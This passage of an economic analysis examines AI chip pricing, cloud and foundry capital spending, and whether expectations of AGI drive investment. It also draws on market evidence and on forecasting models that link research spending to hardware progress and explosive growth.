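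TSMC's gross margin has risen too, from 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, according to its accounts. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives 66.4% for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed the rise in 2025 partly to fuller factories and lower costs, so customers did not necessarily pay more for the same work, but they did not receive all of those savings. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, while its revenue rose 32% (TSMC, 2026). Revenue per wafer therefore rose 13%, partly because customers moved to newer, more expensive processes.

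Memory has also become more expensive, but so far Nvidia has absorbed much of the increase. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is honouring the prices in existing orders and expects its margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. Production costs would then rise from about 25% of revenue to about 28.5%.

Nvidia plans to raise prices for fiscal 2028 and expects its margin to recover to 72–73%. If production costs stayed the same, a 4% price rise would bring the margin to the middle of that range, but returning to 74.8% would take a rise of about 13%. These increases are small compared with the gains from a new generation of chips. They matter more to a company still buying the old generation, because the price-performance of those chips would fall.

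### Why large buyers design their own chips

A cloud company can save money by designing its own accelerator and avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. To show how much, Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 give each chip's computing power per dollar relative to that of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Computing power per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | What customers pay |
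| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | What customers pay |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | What Amazon pays its suppliers |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | What Google pays its suppliers |

Google's TPU scores more than three times as high as the GB200 because of Nvidia's pricing rather than better technology. Customers pay roughly five and a half times what it costs to make Nvidia's B200, the GPU in the GB200 system. If Nvidia charged only the production cost, the GB200 would score nearly 10, well above the TPU. Nvidia's chip therefore probably costs less to make per unit of computing power, even though it costs more to buy.

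Google still saves money at these prices. TPUs with the same peak speed as a $35,000 Nvidia chip cost Google about $10,500, a saving of $24,500. If a new TPU cost $1 billion to design, Google would break even after replacing about 41,000 Nvidia chips, a small number for a company of its size. This calculation leaves out the cost of writing software, and peak speed can be a poor guide to how fast a chip runs real programs.

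Google's TPU and Amazon's first AI chip (2019) both came before the boom, but Nvidia's high margins during the boom made it more attractive to expand such projects and gave other companies a reason to start their own. Microsoft and Meta both announced their own AI chips in 2023. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up 5% of spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks, but about 11% of the computing power sold. Google and Broadcom have since begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and the prices those companies pay will show the chips' market value.

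Nvidia has not said whether it would cut prices in response. Tom's Hardware reports that an analyst asked about this on the company's November 2026 earnings call. Colette Kress, who had just become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang left, did not answer directly.

Custom chips could speed up progress by adding research teams and putting pressure on Nvidia's prices. They also split the market. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each pay for some of the same design work, so research spending across the industry can rise faster than the number of new ideas.

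### Testing research returns against the boom

The long-run records suggest that research returns, r, are about 5. If so, chip quality should eventually grow about five times as fast as research, with both growth rates continuously compounded.

At first sight, the boom suggests an r below 5. Research spending at the five companies grew 21% a year from 2022 to 2025, or about 17% after subtracting growth in pay. If r were 5, spending growth at that rate should eventually make price-performance more than double every year. Measured price-performance grew 49% a year, which implies an r of about 2.6, or between 2.0 and 3.3 with Epoch AI's confidence interval.

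But this result depends on leaving out Intel, which cut its research spending from $17.5 billion in 2022 to about $13.8 billion in 2025. With Intel included, research grew by only about 7% a year after adjusting for pay, and r is about 6. One reason to exclude Intel is that it contributed little to AI accelerators in these years, but counting only the successful companies exaggerates the growth of research. The boom therefore gives about the same range for r as the long-run records, between 3 and 7, and can't narrow it.

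The delay between research and sale is an even bigger problem for the test. The Blackwell chips that caused the jump in price-performance went on sale in 2024, so Nvidia must have done much of the design work before the boom or in its first year. Their manufacturing process dates from 2020. Most of the research behind the measured gains was therefore a response to earlier demand.

Even without delays, the effect would be hard to see so soon. Suppose research had been growing 9% a year for a long time and the boom raised this to 15%, a larger change than the companies' accounts show. The table gives the effect on chip quality if r is 5 or 3 and λ is 1, with continuous compounding.

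| Years of faster research that have reached products | Gain in quality if r is 5 | Gain in quality if r is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 37% | 21% |
| 7 | 81% | 43% |

The effect starts small because a few years of extra research add little to what the industry has already done. If products appear two years after the research behind them, only one year of faster research would have reached buyers by the end of 2025. A gain of 1% is far too small to detect when the estimate of yearly growth ranges from 36% to 66%. Even three years of faster research would not be enough to distinguish an r of 5 from an r of 3.

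The data show no acceleration in price-performance so far. In Epoch AI's comparison, price-performance rose 37-fold from the P100 to the GB300 over about nine years. That is 49% a year, the same as the average since 2023. Growth was faster in the first part of those nine years. The A100, released in 2020, gave roughly ten times as much computing power per dollar as the P100 of 2016, while the GB300, released five years later, gave less than four times as much as the A100.

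Speed alone shows a similar slowdown. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's fastest GPU of 2025 was about 2.5 times as fast as its fastest of 2022, a gain of 36% a year, compared with a long-run rate of 69% for each year's fastest GPU. New generations arrive unevenly, so three years can give a misleading rate, and Nvidia has deliberately favoured arithmetic less precise than 16-bit. The slowdown doesn't mean that the boom has held chips back, because the years before 2020 included a one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

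Nvidia's next generation of data-centre GPUs, Rubin, will probably bring another jump. Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, too late to be included in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia says they can cut the cost of running AI models to as little as a tenth of what it is on Blackwell. But Rubin is Nvidia's first data-centre GPU made on the 3-nanometre process, which phone buyers had helped pay for, so a jump in 2026 would not by itself be evidence that research during the boom had improved the hardware. At TSMC's usual pace, a process that it began developing in 2024 would be ready between 2029 and 2031, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs might not use it for another two or three years.

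## Whether the prospect of AGI attracts investment

A company that orders AI chips or builds a chip factory has to guess what customers will want several years later. Some of the people making these guesses expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If that belief raises spending, it could speed up hardware progress before ordinary customers have shown they will pay for better hardware.

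A buyer of AI chips can have three motives. It may already have more orders than its data centres can handle. It may expect ordinary uses of AI, such as chatbots and programming tools, to keep growing. Or it may think AGI could arrive while its equipment is still in use, and want to own plenty of computing power when that happens.

The prospect of AGI can tip an investment decision without being the main reason for it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, and the owner expects ordinary customers to bring in $95 billion over its life. If the owner also sees a 2% chance that AGI will make the data centre worth an extra $500 billion, the expected return rises to $105 billion and the project goes ahead. Ordinary customers still account for about 90% of that return.

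### What the cloud companies spend, and why

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest buyers of AI hardware. Their combined capital expenditure rose from about $250 billion in 2024 to roughly $400 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their plans for 2026.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
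| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Higher prices also explain part of the increase. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to more expensive components, according to bubbles.town (2026).

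Amazon and Google both expect to spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

Existing orders explain much of this spending. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work by spring 2026. In the third quarter, Google's cloud sales doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI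 bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that the investment can make sense without AGI, though the margin for error is not large. At the third-quarter rate, the three cloud businesses were bringing in about $157 billion a year more than a year earlier. Google says that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If the three businesses spent $450 billion on cloud equipment and buildings over those twelve months, in the same proportions, and the buildings last 20 years, the equipment and buildings would lose about $57 billion of value a year. That would leave about $100 billion of the extra sales for electricity, staff and profit, or about half as much if servers last only three years.

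But some of the orders come from companies that are trying to build AGI. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future sales it had under contract. OpenAI has to pay with money from its customers and investors, and some of those investors are betting on AGI. Demand that looks ordinary to Microsoft can therefore depend on those investors' belief in AGI. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply in March, but that market analysts could not yet connect AI investment to appreciable returns.

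Expected growth in ordinary AI use explains much of the rest. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly sales within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion in that time would take growth of 18% to 40% a year. The forecast is ambitious, but Jassy based it on companies moving more work to the cloud and using more AI, not on AGI.

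Executives at the cloud companies seldom give AGI as their reason for investing. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, in the companies' October earnings calls and found none at Amazon or Google. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for faster economic growth instead. Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2024 that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for spare computers.

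Meta is the exception among the four. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta was building early so that it would be ready if superintelligence arrived soon. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta could use the computers in its existing business or slow construction for a while. His reasoning combined all three motives.

Executives' statements about AGI are weak evidence of what they believe. An executive speaking to cautious shareholders has a reason to avoid the subject, and an AI founder who needs to raise money has a reason to bring it up often.

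### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI and its partners have cited AGI much more openly. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In the announcement, the partners said they looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI". SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said at the White House that he expected AGI very soon and superintelligence after that.

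The headline figure was planned investment, and the partners did not have all the money when they announced it. By September 2025, OpenAI said it had chosen sites that would require more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Other companies bear much of the risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has provided $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

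OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an even larger plan for chip manufacturing. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was seeking $5–7 trillion, including money from the United Arab Emirates, to expand the world's capacity to make chips and run AI. Global chip sales in 2023 were about $530 billion. The newspaper also reported that Altman often complained that there were too few chips for OpenAI's pursuit of AGI.

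The New York Times later reported that Altman had suggested 36 new factories to TSMC. At $25 billion each, they would cost $900 billion, so most of the larger figure must have been for other things, such as power stations and data centres. TSMC did not agree. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said publicly in June 2024 that Altman was too aggressive for him to believe.

Spending has since come closer to Altman's figures than Wei probably expected. If the four cloud companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will have spent about $2.4 trillion over four years. But Altman was asking manufacturers to build for demand that did not yet exist, whereas the cloud companies spent in stages as their sales grew, and each could have stopped if customers had lost interest.

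### How TSMC changed its mind

TSMC responded slowly to the boom. Its capital expenditure fell from $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, then rose to $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year.

An analyst on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked Wei whether AI might be a bubble. Wei answered that he was "very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their business, and one said it had brought more users to its social media. He also checked their finances and found they were "very rich". TSMC's own factories had become 1–2% more productive by using AI, which also reassured him.

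Wei also asked whether there would be enough electricity. One cloud company told him that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck.

Wei wanted to know whether AI was already making money and whether the buyers could pay, and none of these checks concerned AGI. TSMC did, however, rely on a forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly ninefold overall. When asked how long the boom would last, Wei said he did not know.

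Demand soon exceeded the January plan. Eastmoney's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026) quotes a TSMC executive on the company's estimate of the equipment it would need for 2026. The estimate was 50% higher after one quarter than at the end of 2025, and 90% higher by July.

In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion. Wei gave growing demand and pressure from customers as the main reason, and higher equipment prices as the second. The midpoint of the budget rose only 15%, far less than the estimate of equipment needs. TSMC probably can't get all the extra machines at once and will pay for many of them in later years. It has also said it will spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

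By October TSMC had nearly 20 chip and packaging factories under way, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It left its budget for the year unchanged that month but was still checking demand. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews reports that the company sent teams to the United States to see how quickly its customers' customers were building data centres and whether they had power.

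TSMC's shareholders were not pushing it to spend more. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reports that analysts had expected a 2026 budget of $53.6 billion and that the shares fell after the July announcement.

### Whether TSMC's caution limits AI

In January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC was slowing AI. Cloud companies sharply increased their spending after ChatGPT's release, but TSMC did not. Chip factories take years to build, so TSMC's low investment in 2023 and 2024 led to a later chip shortage. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all reported more demand than they could serve, so they were losing sales.

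Thompson thinks TSMC avoided the risk of paying for empty factories by leaving its cloud customers with the risk of losing revenue if it builds too few. The lost revenue is harder to notice because missed sales don't bankrupt anyone. He thinks only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk, and that begging it to expand won't help.

He also gives the case for TSMC's caution. Almost all of a foundry's costs are for factories and machines, and these costs don't fall when customers leave. Suppose a factory costs $25 billion and lasts five years, so it depreciates by $5 billion a year. When full, it brings in $10 billion a year and costs $2.5 billion to run, for a profit of $2.5 billion. When half full, its sales and running costs halve but its depreciation doesn't, so it loses $1.25 billion a year.

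The greater danger is that empty factories would weaken TSMC's position in price negotiations with all its customers. Its 2026 sales should be about $175 billion, so a 5% price cut would cost it almost $9 billion a year, several times the loss from one half-empty factory.

TSMC also has much less to gain from each extra AI chip than its customers do. Its gross profit on an Nvidia B200 is roughly $1,300, while Nvidia makes nearly $29,000 on the same chip. A shortage that costs TSMC fairly little can therefore be very expensive for Nvidia.

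It is less clear that the number of wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers make chips on) limited AI in 2025. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarcer, so extra wafers alone would not have produced many more accelerators. TSMC also does much of the packaging, so its caution could still have caused part of the shortage, but memory makers needed to expand too.

Thompson's prediction about competition has some support. In July Wei said that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans new factories, and in October he said it would not "leave food on the table for others". *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Intel raised its own 2026 budget from $18 billion to $20 billion. Elon Musk wants his planned chip factory, Terafab, to start volume production in the second half of 2028. But TSMC was at the same time raising its budget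 because of its customers' orders, so nobody can tell how much competition added.

Even after the July increase, TSMC's budget was only about 50% higher than in 2025, while the four cloud companies planned to spend about 80% more. Mint's *'No more wafers'* reports that Wei joked at the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona factory that he had no more wafers to share with his customers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, went on stage a few minutes later and asked him for more.

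### How buyers take on suppliers' risk

The buyer of a scarce part often has more to gain than its maker, so the buyer can offer to bear some of the risk of expanding production, for example by paying in advance. Suppose a memory company needs $10 billion for a new factory, and a customer pays it $4 billion now in return for chips later. If the customer cancels and forfeits the payment, the memory company has only $6 billion of its own money at stake.

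A long-term contract can have a similar effect without advance payment. The customer promises to buy a certain amount each year, and may have to pay even if it no longer wants the parts. The supplier can also borrow against the contract. But the contract protects the supplier only if the customer stays solvent and the supplier is willing to enforce it against one of its largest customers.

Nvidia has made such promises, and Tom's Hardware reports that its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in summer and $390 billion in October. Long-term contracts for memory account for most of the increase in the last quarter. The October total is 1.8 times Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026.

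| When Nvidia expects to buy | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion |

More than half of the total falls in fiscal 2028, and little of it goes beyond 2029. Nvidia is therefore mostly betting on demand over the next two years. That is too soon to reflect a bet on AGI that might arrive in the 2030s, but it gives suppliers enough time to add machines. Nvidia has also said it might pay suppliers in advance or help them finance new factories.

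Nvidia is taking on risk from its customers too. Besides the credit support for the Ohio campus, it has $32 billion of agreements that guarantee smaller cloud companies a minimum income. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia might have to cover it, and might also lose future chip sales to OpenAI while still having to buy the memory it had ordered for those chips. TSMC refuses to make such deals. Wei said in July that the company did not finance its customers or their customers.

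Google has even larger obligations than Nvidia, with $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. These cover energy as well as equipment, and Google does not say how much is for chips.

Most of these agreements pay for more production, but customers can also fund research this way. In 2012 ASML was developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography and machines for larger silicon wafers. Both were so expensive and uncertain that ASML asked its largest customers to share the cost. Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion for research over five years. That was about €276 million a year, almost half of what ASML spent on research in 2012.

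The three companies also bought 23% of ASML's shares for about €3.9 billion, but ASML passed this money on to its other shareholders, so the money did not pay for research. The shares let these customers profit if the research succeeded. Without the shares, they would have had little advantage over other chipmakers, since ASML was free to sell the new machines to everyone.

The industry gave up on larger wafers, for which Intel had set aside two thirds of its research money. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography worked, but it didn't reach large-scale production until about 2019. Manufacturers now use it for all leading AI accelerators. Intel had promised 60% of the research money, but TSMC and Samsung were the first to use the machines in volume. The deal shows that customers can pay for research whose benefits they can't keep to themselves, at least when there are only a few of them and they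 all need the result. These customers wanted better chips for phones and computers, so the deal had nothing to do with AGI.

### How much of the money reaches research

Most of the new investment goes toward making more chips rather than better ones. TSMC said in January 2026 that it had spent $167 billion on capital expenditure and $30 billion on research over the previous five years.

Only a small share of the cloud companies' spending pays for research. Suppose 65 cents of each dollar goes to makers of servers and networking equipment, which spend 7% of their sales on research, as Nvidia did in mid-2026. Suppose they also pay a quarter of what they receive to their own suppliers, which spend 7% on research too. Then about 6 cents of the original dollar pays for research. At that rate, four companies spending a combined $730 billion would fund roughly $40 billion of research. An extra dollar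 would probably add less than 6 cents, because chip companies' research budgets have grown more slowly than their sales.

Some capital expenditure does improve chips. A new manufacturing process is useless until someone builds factories for it, and TSMC says that its 2-nanometre process needs much more equipment per wafer than its 3-nanometre process. The company planned to spend 70–80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes. That includes both the first factories for new processes and extra factories for the 3-nanometre process, so the share that supports technical progress is unclear.

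Belief in AGI may favour buying more chips over developing better ones even more strongly than ordinary demand does. A company that expects AGI in 2029 gains little by then from a manufacturing process that will reach volume production in 2032. It would do better to buy as many of today's chips as it can. By contrast, a company that expects AI use to grow steadily for 20 years has good reason to fund long research projects. AGI could also make later chips more valuable, but only to a company that expects to survive the change and profit from it.

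### What bond yields suggest

Financial markets provide evidence about AGI that doesn't depend on what executives say. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money.

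A simple version of the argument is

r = ρ + γg + x

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, γ measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect 10% growth. It also rises to 11% if they expect 2% growth and an 8% risk of extinction each year.

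When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument, the American government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within that time, for better or worse. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same argument and adds that share prices should fall at companies whose work AGI could replace. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise before AGI arrives. If rich people will control most of the AI labour, everyone has a reason to compete for wealth beforehand.

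Interest rates could stay low even if many investors believed in AGI. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. A rise in rates is weak evidence that investors expect AGI, because rates also depend on government borrowing and central banks. The 30-year rate had risen to about 2.5% above inflation by 2025, but few economists would attribute most of that to AGI. Most importantly, executives rather than bond investors decide how many chips to buy. A few executives who believe in AGI can order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, even if almost everyone in the bond market disagrees.

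A second kind of study looks at changes in bond yields, the yearly returns investors get at current prices. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fell around the release dates of major AI models. Under a simple version of the interest-rate argument, this means the new models made investors expect less growth, less risk of extinction or both. That would be odd, since an impressive new model would seem to make transformative AI more likely.

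Their later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 release dates at four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi now say more cautiously that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

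Other economists have tried to explain the direction of the change. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether falling yields must mean bad news for growth. Investors may expect AI to make the economy grow faster and government debt easier to repay, which would make government bonds safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and in the other after releases of closed models. Investors may therefore care about who profits from AI as well as how capable it is.

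These studies are fairly good evidence that investors notice new AI models, but they can't show how likely investors think AGI is. A change in yields shows only that opinions changed, and how to interpret the direction of that change depends on which theory is right. Thirty releases are also a small sample, and many other things move bond yields in the same weeks.

### What share prices suggest

Share prices are more closely connected to chip spending, and by late 2026 shareholders were increasingly unhappy with that spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending forecast by $15 billion in July, and its shares fell more than 7% despite record profits, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). They fell another 13% in one day in October, after a quarter in which investment made the company's cash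 flow negative.

This suggests executives believe in the investment more than their shareholders do. They may expect AGI, know more about future orders or fear losing to a competitor. Some can also ignore other shareholders for a while, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Google's two founders control most of the votes at Alphabet. Ignoring them will be harder if the companies need more outside money. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

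The main index of semiconductor shares fell about 12% on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. Nvidia fell 9.3%, losing more than $440 billion in value, while AMD and Micron each fell about 17%, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index with many technology companies, closed more than 10% below its 6 October record.

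The fall in tech stocks had more to do with construction and financing than with AGI. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would lead to limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Higher interest rates had also made it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet fell only about 2% that day. Investors seem to have worried mainly about how many chips cloud companies could install, rather than whether AI was useful.

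Nvidia's share price also suggests that investors are not counting on AGI. After the fall, the company was worth about $4.3 trillion, only 16 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter. Investors who confidently expected AGI to need far more Nvidia chips would pay more. But investors could still believe in AGI if they expected Google's TPU and other competitors to take much of the profit.

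The largest companies pay for chip research from their profits, so the fall in share prices does not directly threaten it. TSMC had $110 billion in cash and other liquid investments in mid-2026. A cut in orders would matter much more. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the analyst Zavier Wong says that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies developed new models more slowly. Nvidia was not expecting a slowdown, and later in November it raised its forecast for sales growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%.

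## How forecasting models link spending to progress

Researchers who forecast when AI will match human abilities have to guess what chips will be like decades from now. In early models, chips improve at a steady pace regardless of how much companies spend. Later models tie that pace to research budgets, which grow as AI becomes more valuable.

### A fixed trend

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) lists her best guesses. She guessed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years until it reached a maximum, and that software would improve at about the same pace as hardware. She also guessed that spending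 on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of American GDP, and then grow 3% a year.

Together, these trends multiply the effective size of the largest training run by 10,000 in about 11 years, or in 15 years once spending growth has slowed to 3%. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 10,000-fold as its rough guess for the gap between an AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and one that can do all of it, though it also treats a 10-fold or a 100-million-fold gap as plausible.

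Cotra's forecast assumes that hardware price-performance grows 32% a year, but Epoch AI has measured growth of 49% a year since 2023. A fixed trend is still a reasonable starting point, since simple extrapolation has forecast the costs of many technologies almost as well as models that include production. But in Cotra's forecast, spending only buys more chips, and chip companies' research budgets have no effect on price-performance.

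### Davidson's hardware equations

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to include that effect. It adds up each year's inputs to hardware research (physical capital, human researchers, and AI systems that do some of the researchers' tasks), then reduces the total somewhat to allow for duplicated work. In the model, once AI starts to automate a noticeable share of the economy, investors respond and research spending grows faster.

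Hardware quality depends on the total of these inputs so far:

H = H₀ × (Q/Q₀)^r

Q is cumulative research, and H₀ and Q₀ are the starting values. The equation is the research production function from economic theory, written in terms of cumulative research. Davidson sets r at about 5. Suppose research has long been growing 7% a year. One more year at the current level adds about 7% to the cumulative total, which makes chips 40% better. If companies did twice as much research that year, chips would become 93% better, ignoring duplicated work.

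The model includes a lag of about a year before a discovery improves the chips on sale. A year is reasonable for some changes in chip design, but far too short for a new manufacturing process. The model also caps H to represent physical limits.

The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that heavy demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, depending on how quickly manufacturers can expand, but does not analyse how large this effect might be.

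### What GATE adds

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, treats expansion in more detail and also calculates how much research is worth funding. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, AI chips, chip research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. As AI learns to do more jobs, chips become more valuable and the planner funds more research on them. Real companies would probably fund less because they keep only part of the benefit, and the model has an optional setting that accounts for this.

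The growth equation for chips has the same form as Davidson's, but its input is money. Money is a poor substitute for scarce researchers. For software research, *GATE* assumes that a 1% larger budget adds 0.35% to research labour, and that 1% more labour speeds up progress by 0.4%. Under these assumptions, doubling the software budget makes progress only about 10% faster.

Better hardware also takes time to spread because a new chip design helps only the people who buy the new chip, whereas a software improvement can help every chip already in use. *GATE* assumes that owners lose 30% of their computing power a year as chips fail or become obsolete. If chips suddenly became twice as good and owners kept spending just what it had previously taken to replace their losses, their total computing power would be 26% higher after a year.

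Buying faster than that gets expensive. In the model, the cost of new computing power, relative to its normal price, is

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

where x is the amount added in a year as a share of what already exists. The default values are 2 years for a and 4 for χ. Adding 10% costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times.

That looks too steep for the recent boom. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that the stock of AI computing power more than doubled each year on average from 2023 to 2025, yet a dollar bought more of it over time. One reason is that AI used only a small share of the world's advanced silicon, so it could expand without waiting for new factories. The formula may fit better once AI's growth depends on new factories. *GATE* is probably too optimistic about how quickly those can be built. It relies on a study of 635 construction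 projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of building to production, and TSMC's factories now take longer.

Finally, the model slows chip progress gradually as it approaches a maximum, H_max. It multiplies the growth rate by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

If chips can improve at most a millionfold from today's level, this factor falls to one half after a thousandfold improvement. A separate limit on waste heat caps the world's total computing power at the equivalent of several million billion H100s, which is too high to matter in practice for a long time.

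### When progress pays for more progress

In these models, better AI leads to more research, which leads to better AI. Davidson and colleagues (2026) ask when this makes growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. They study an economy with several kinds of research, each of which can help the others, and find two feedback loops. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for research. In the technological loop, AI does part of the research, so progress in chips or software provides more and better researchers in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

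Suppose, in a simplified version with only chip research, that AI does a share *a* of the research. Chips that are 1% better let companies run 1% more AI researchers, which adds about *a*% to the total research effort. The same improvement makes further progress β% harder. If λ is 1, growth accelerates when *a* is larger than β. With β at 0.2, the estimate from the long-run records, AI would have to do more than 20% of chip research for growth to accelerate, but if β were 1, even full automation would only keep growth steady.

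The economic loop adds to *a*, but it is currently weak. If computing accounts for 1% of the economy's costs, chips that are 1% better raise output by only about 0.01%. If AI did half of all work, the same improvement would raise output by closer to 0.5%, which is more than enough to offset a β of 0.2 even without automating chip research.

When AI also does software research, the condition becomes

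(a_chips / β_chips) + (a_software / β_software) > 1

Since 1/β is r, each term is the share of research that AI does multiplied by the returns to that research. A fairly pessimistic r for software is 0.8, Epoch AI's estimate for computer chess. With that value, fully automating software research gives a total of 0.8, so progress would slow down. Automating 5% of chip research as well adds 0.25 if β for chips is 0.2, which brings the total above 1. If β for chips is 1, it adds only 0.05 and progress still slows down. Automating a little chip research can matter more than automating a lot of other research, but only if the low estimate of β is right.

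The simulation by Davidson and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They set it to match recent trends in AI, then fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it. They also consider bottlenecks, where AI systems doing research have to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. The result still holds if AI takes over those tasks quickly enough.

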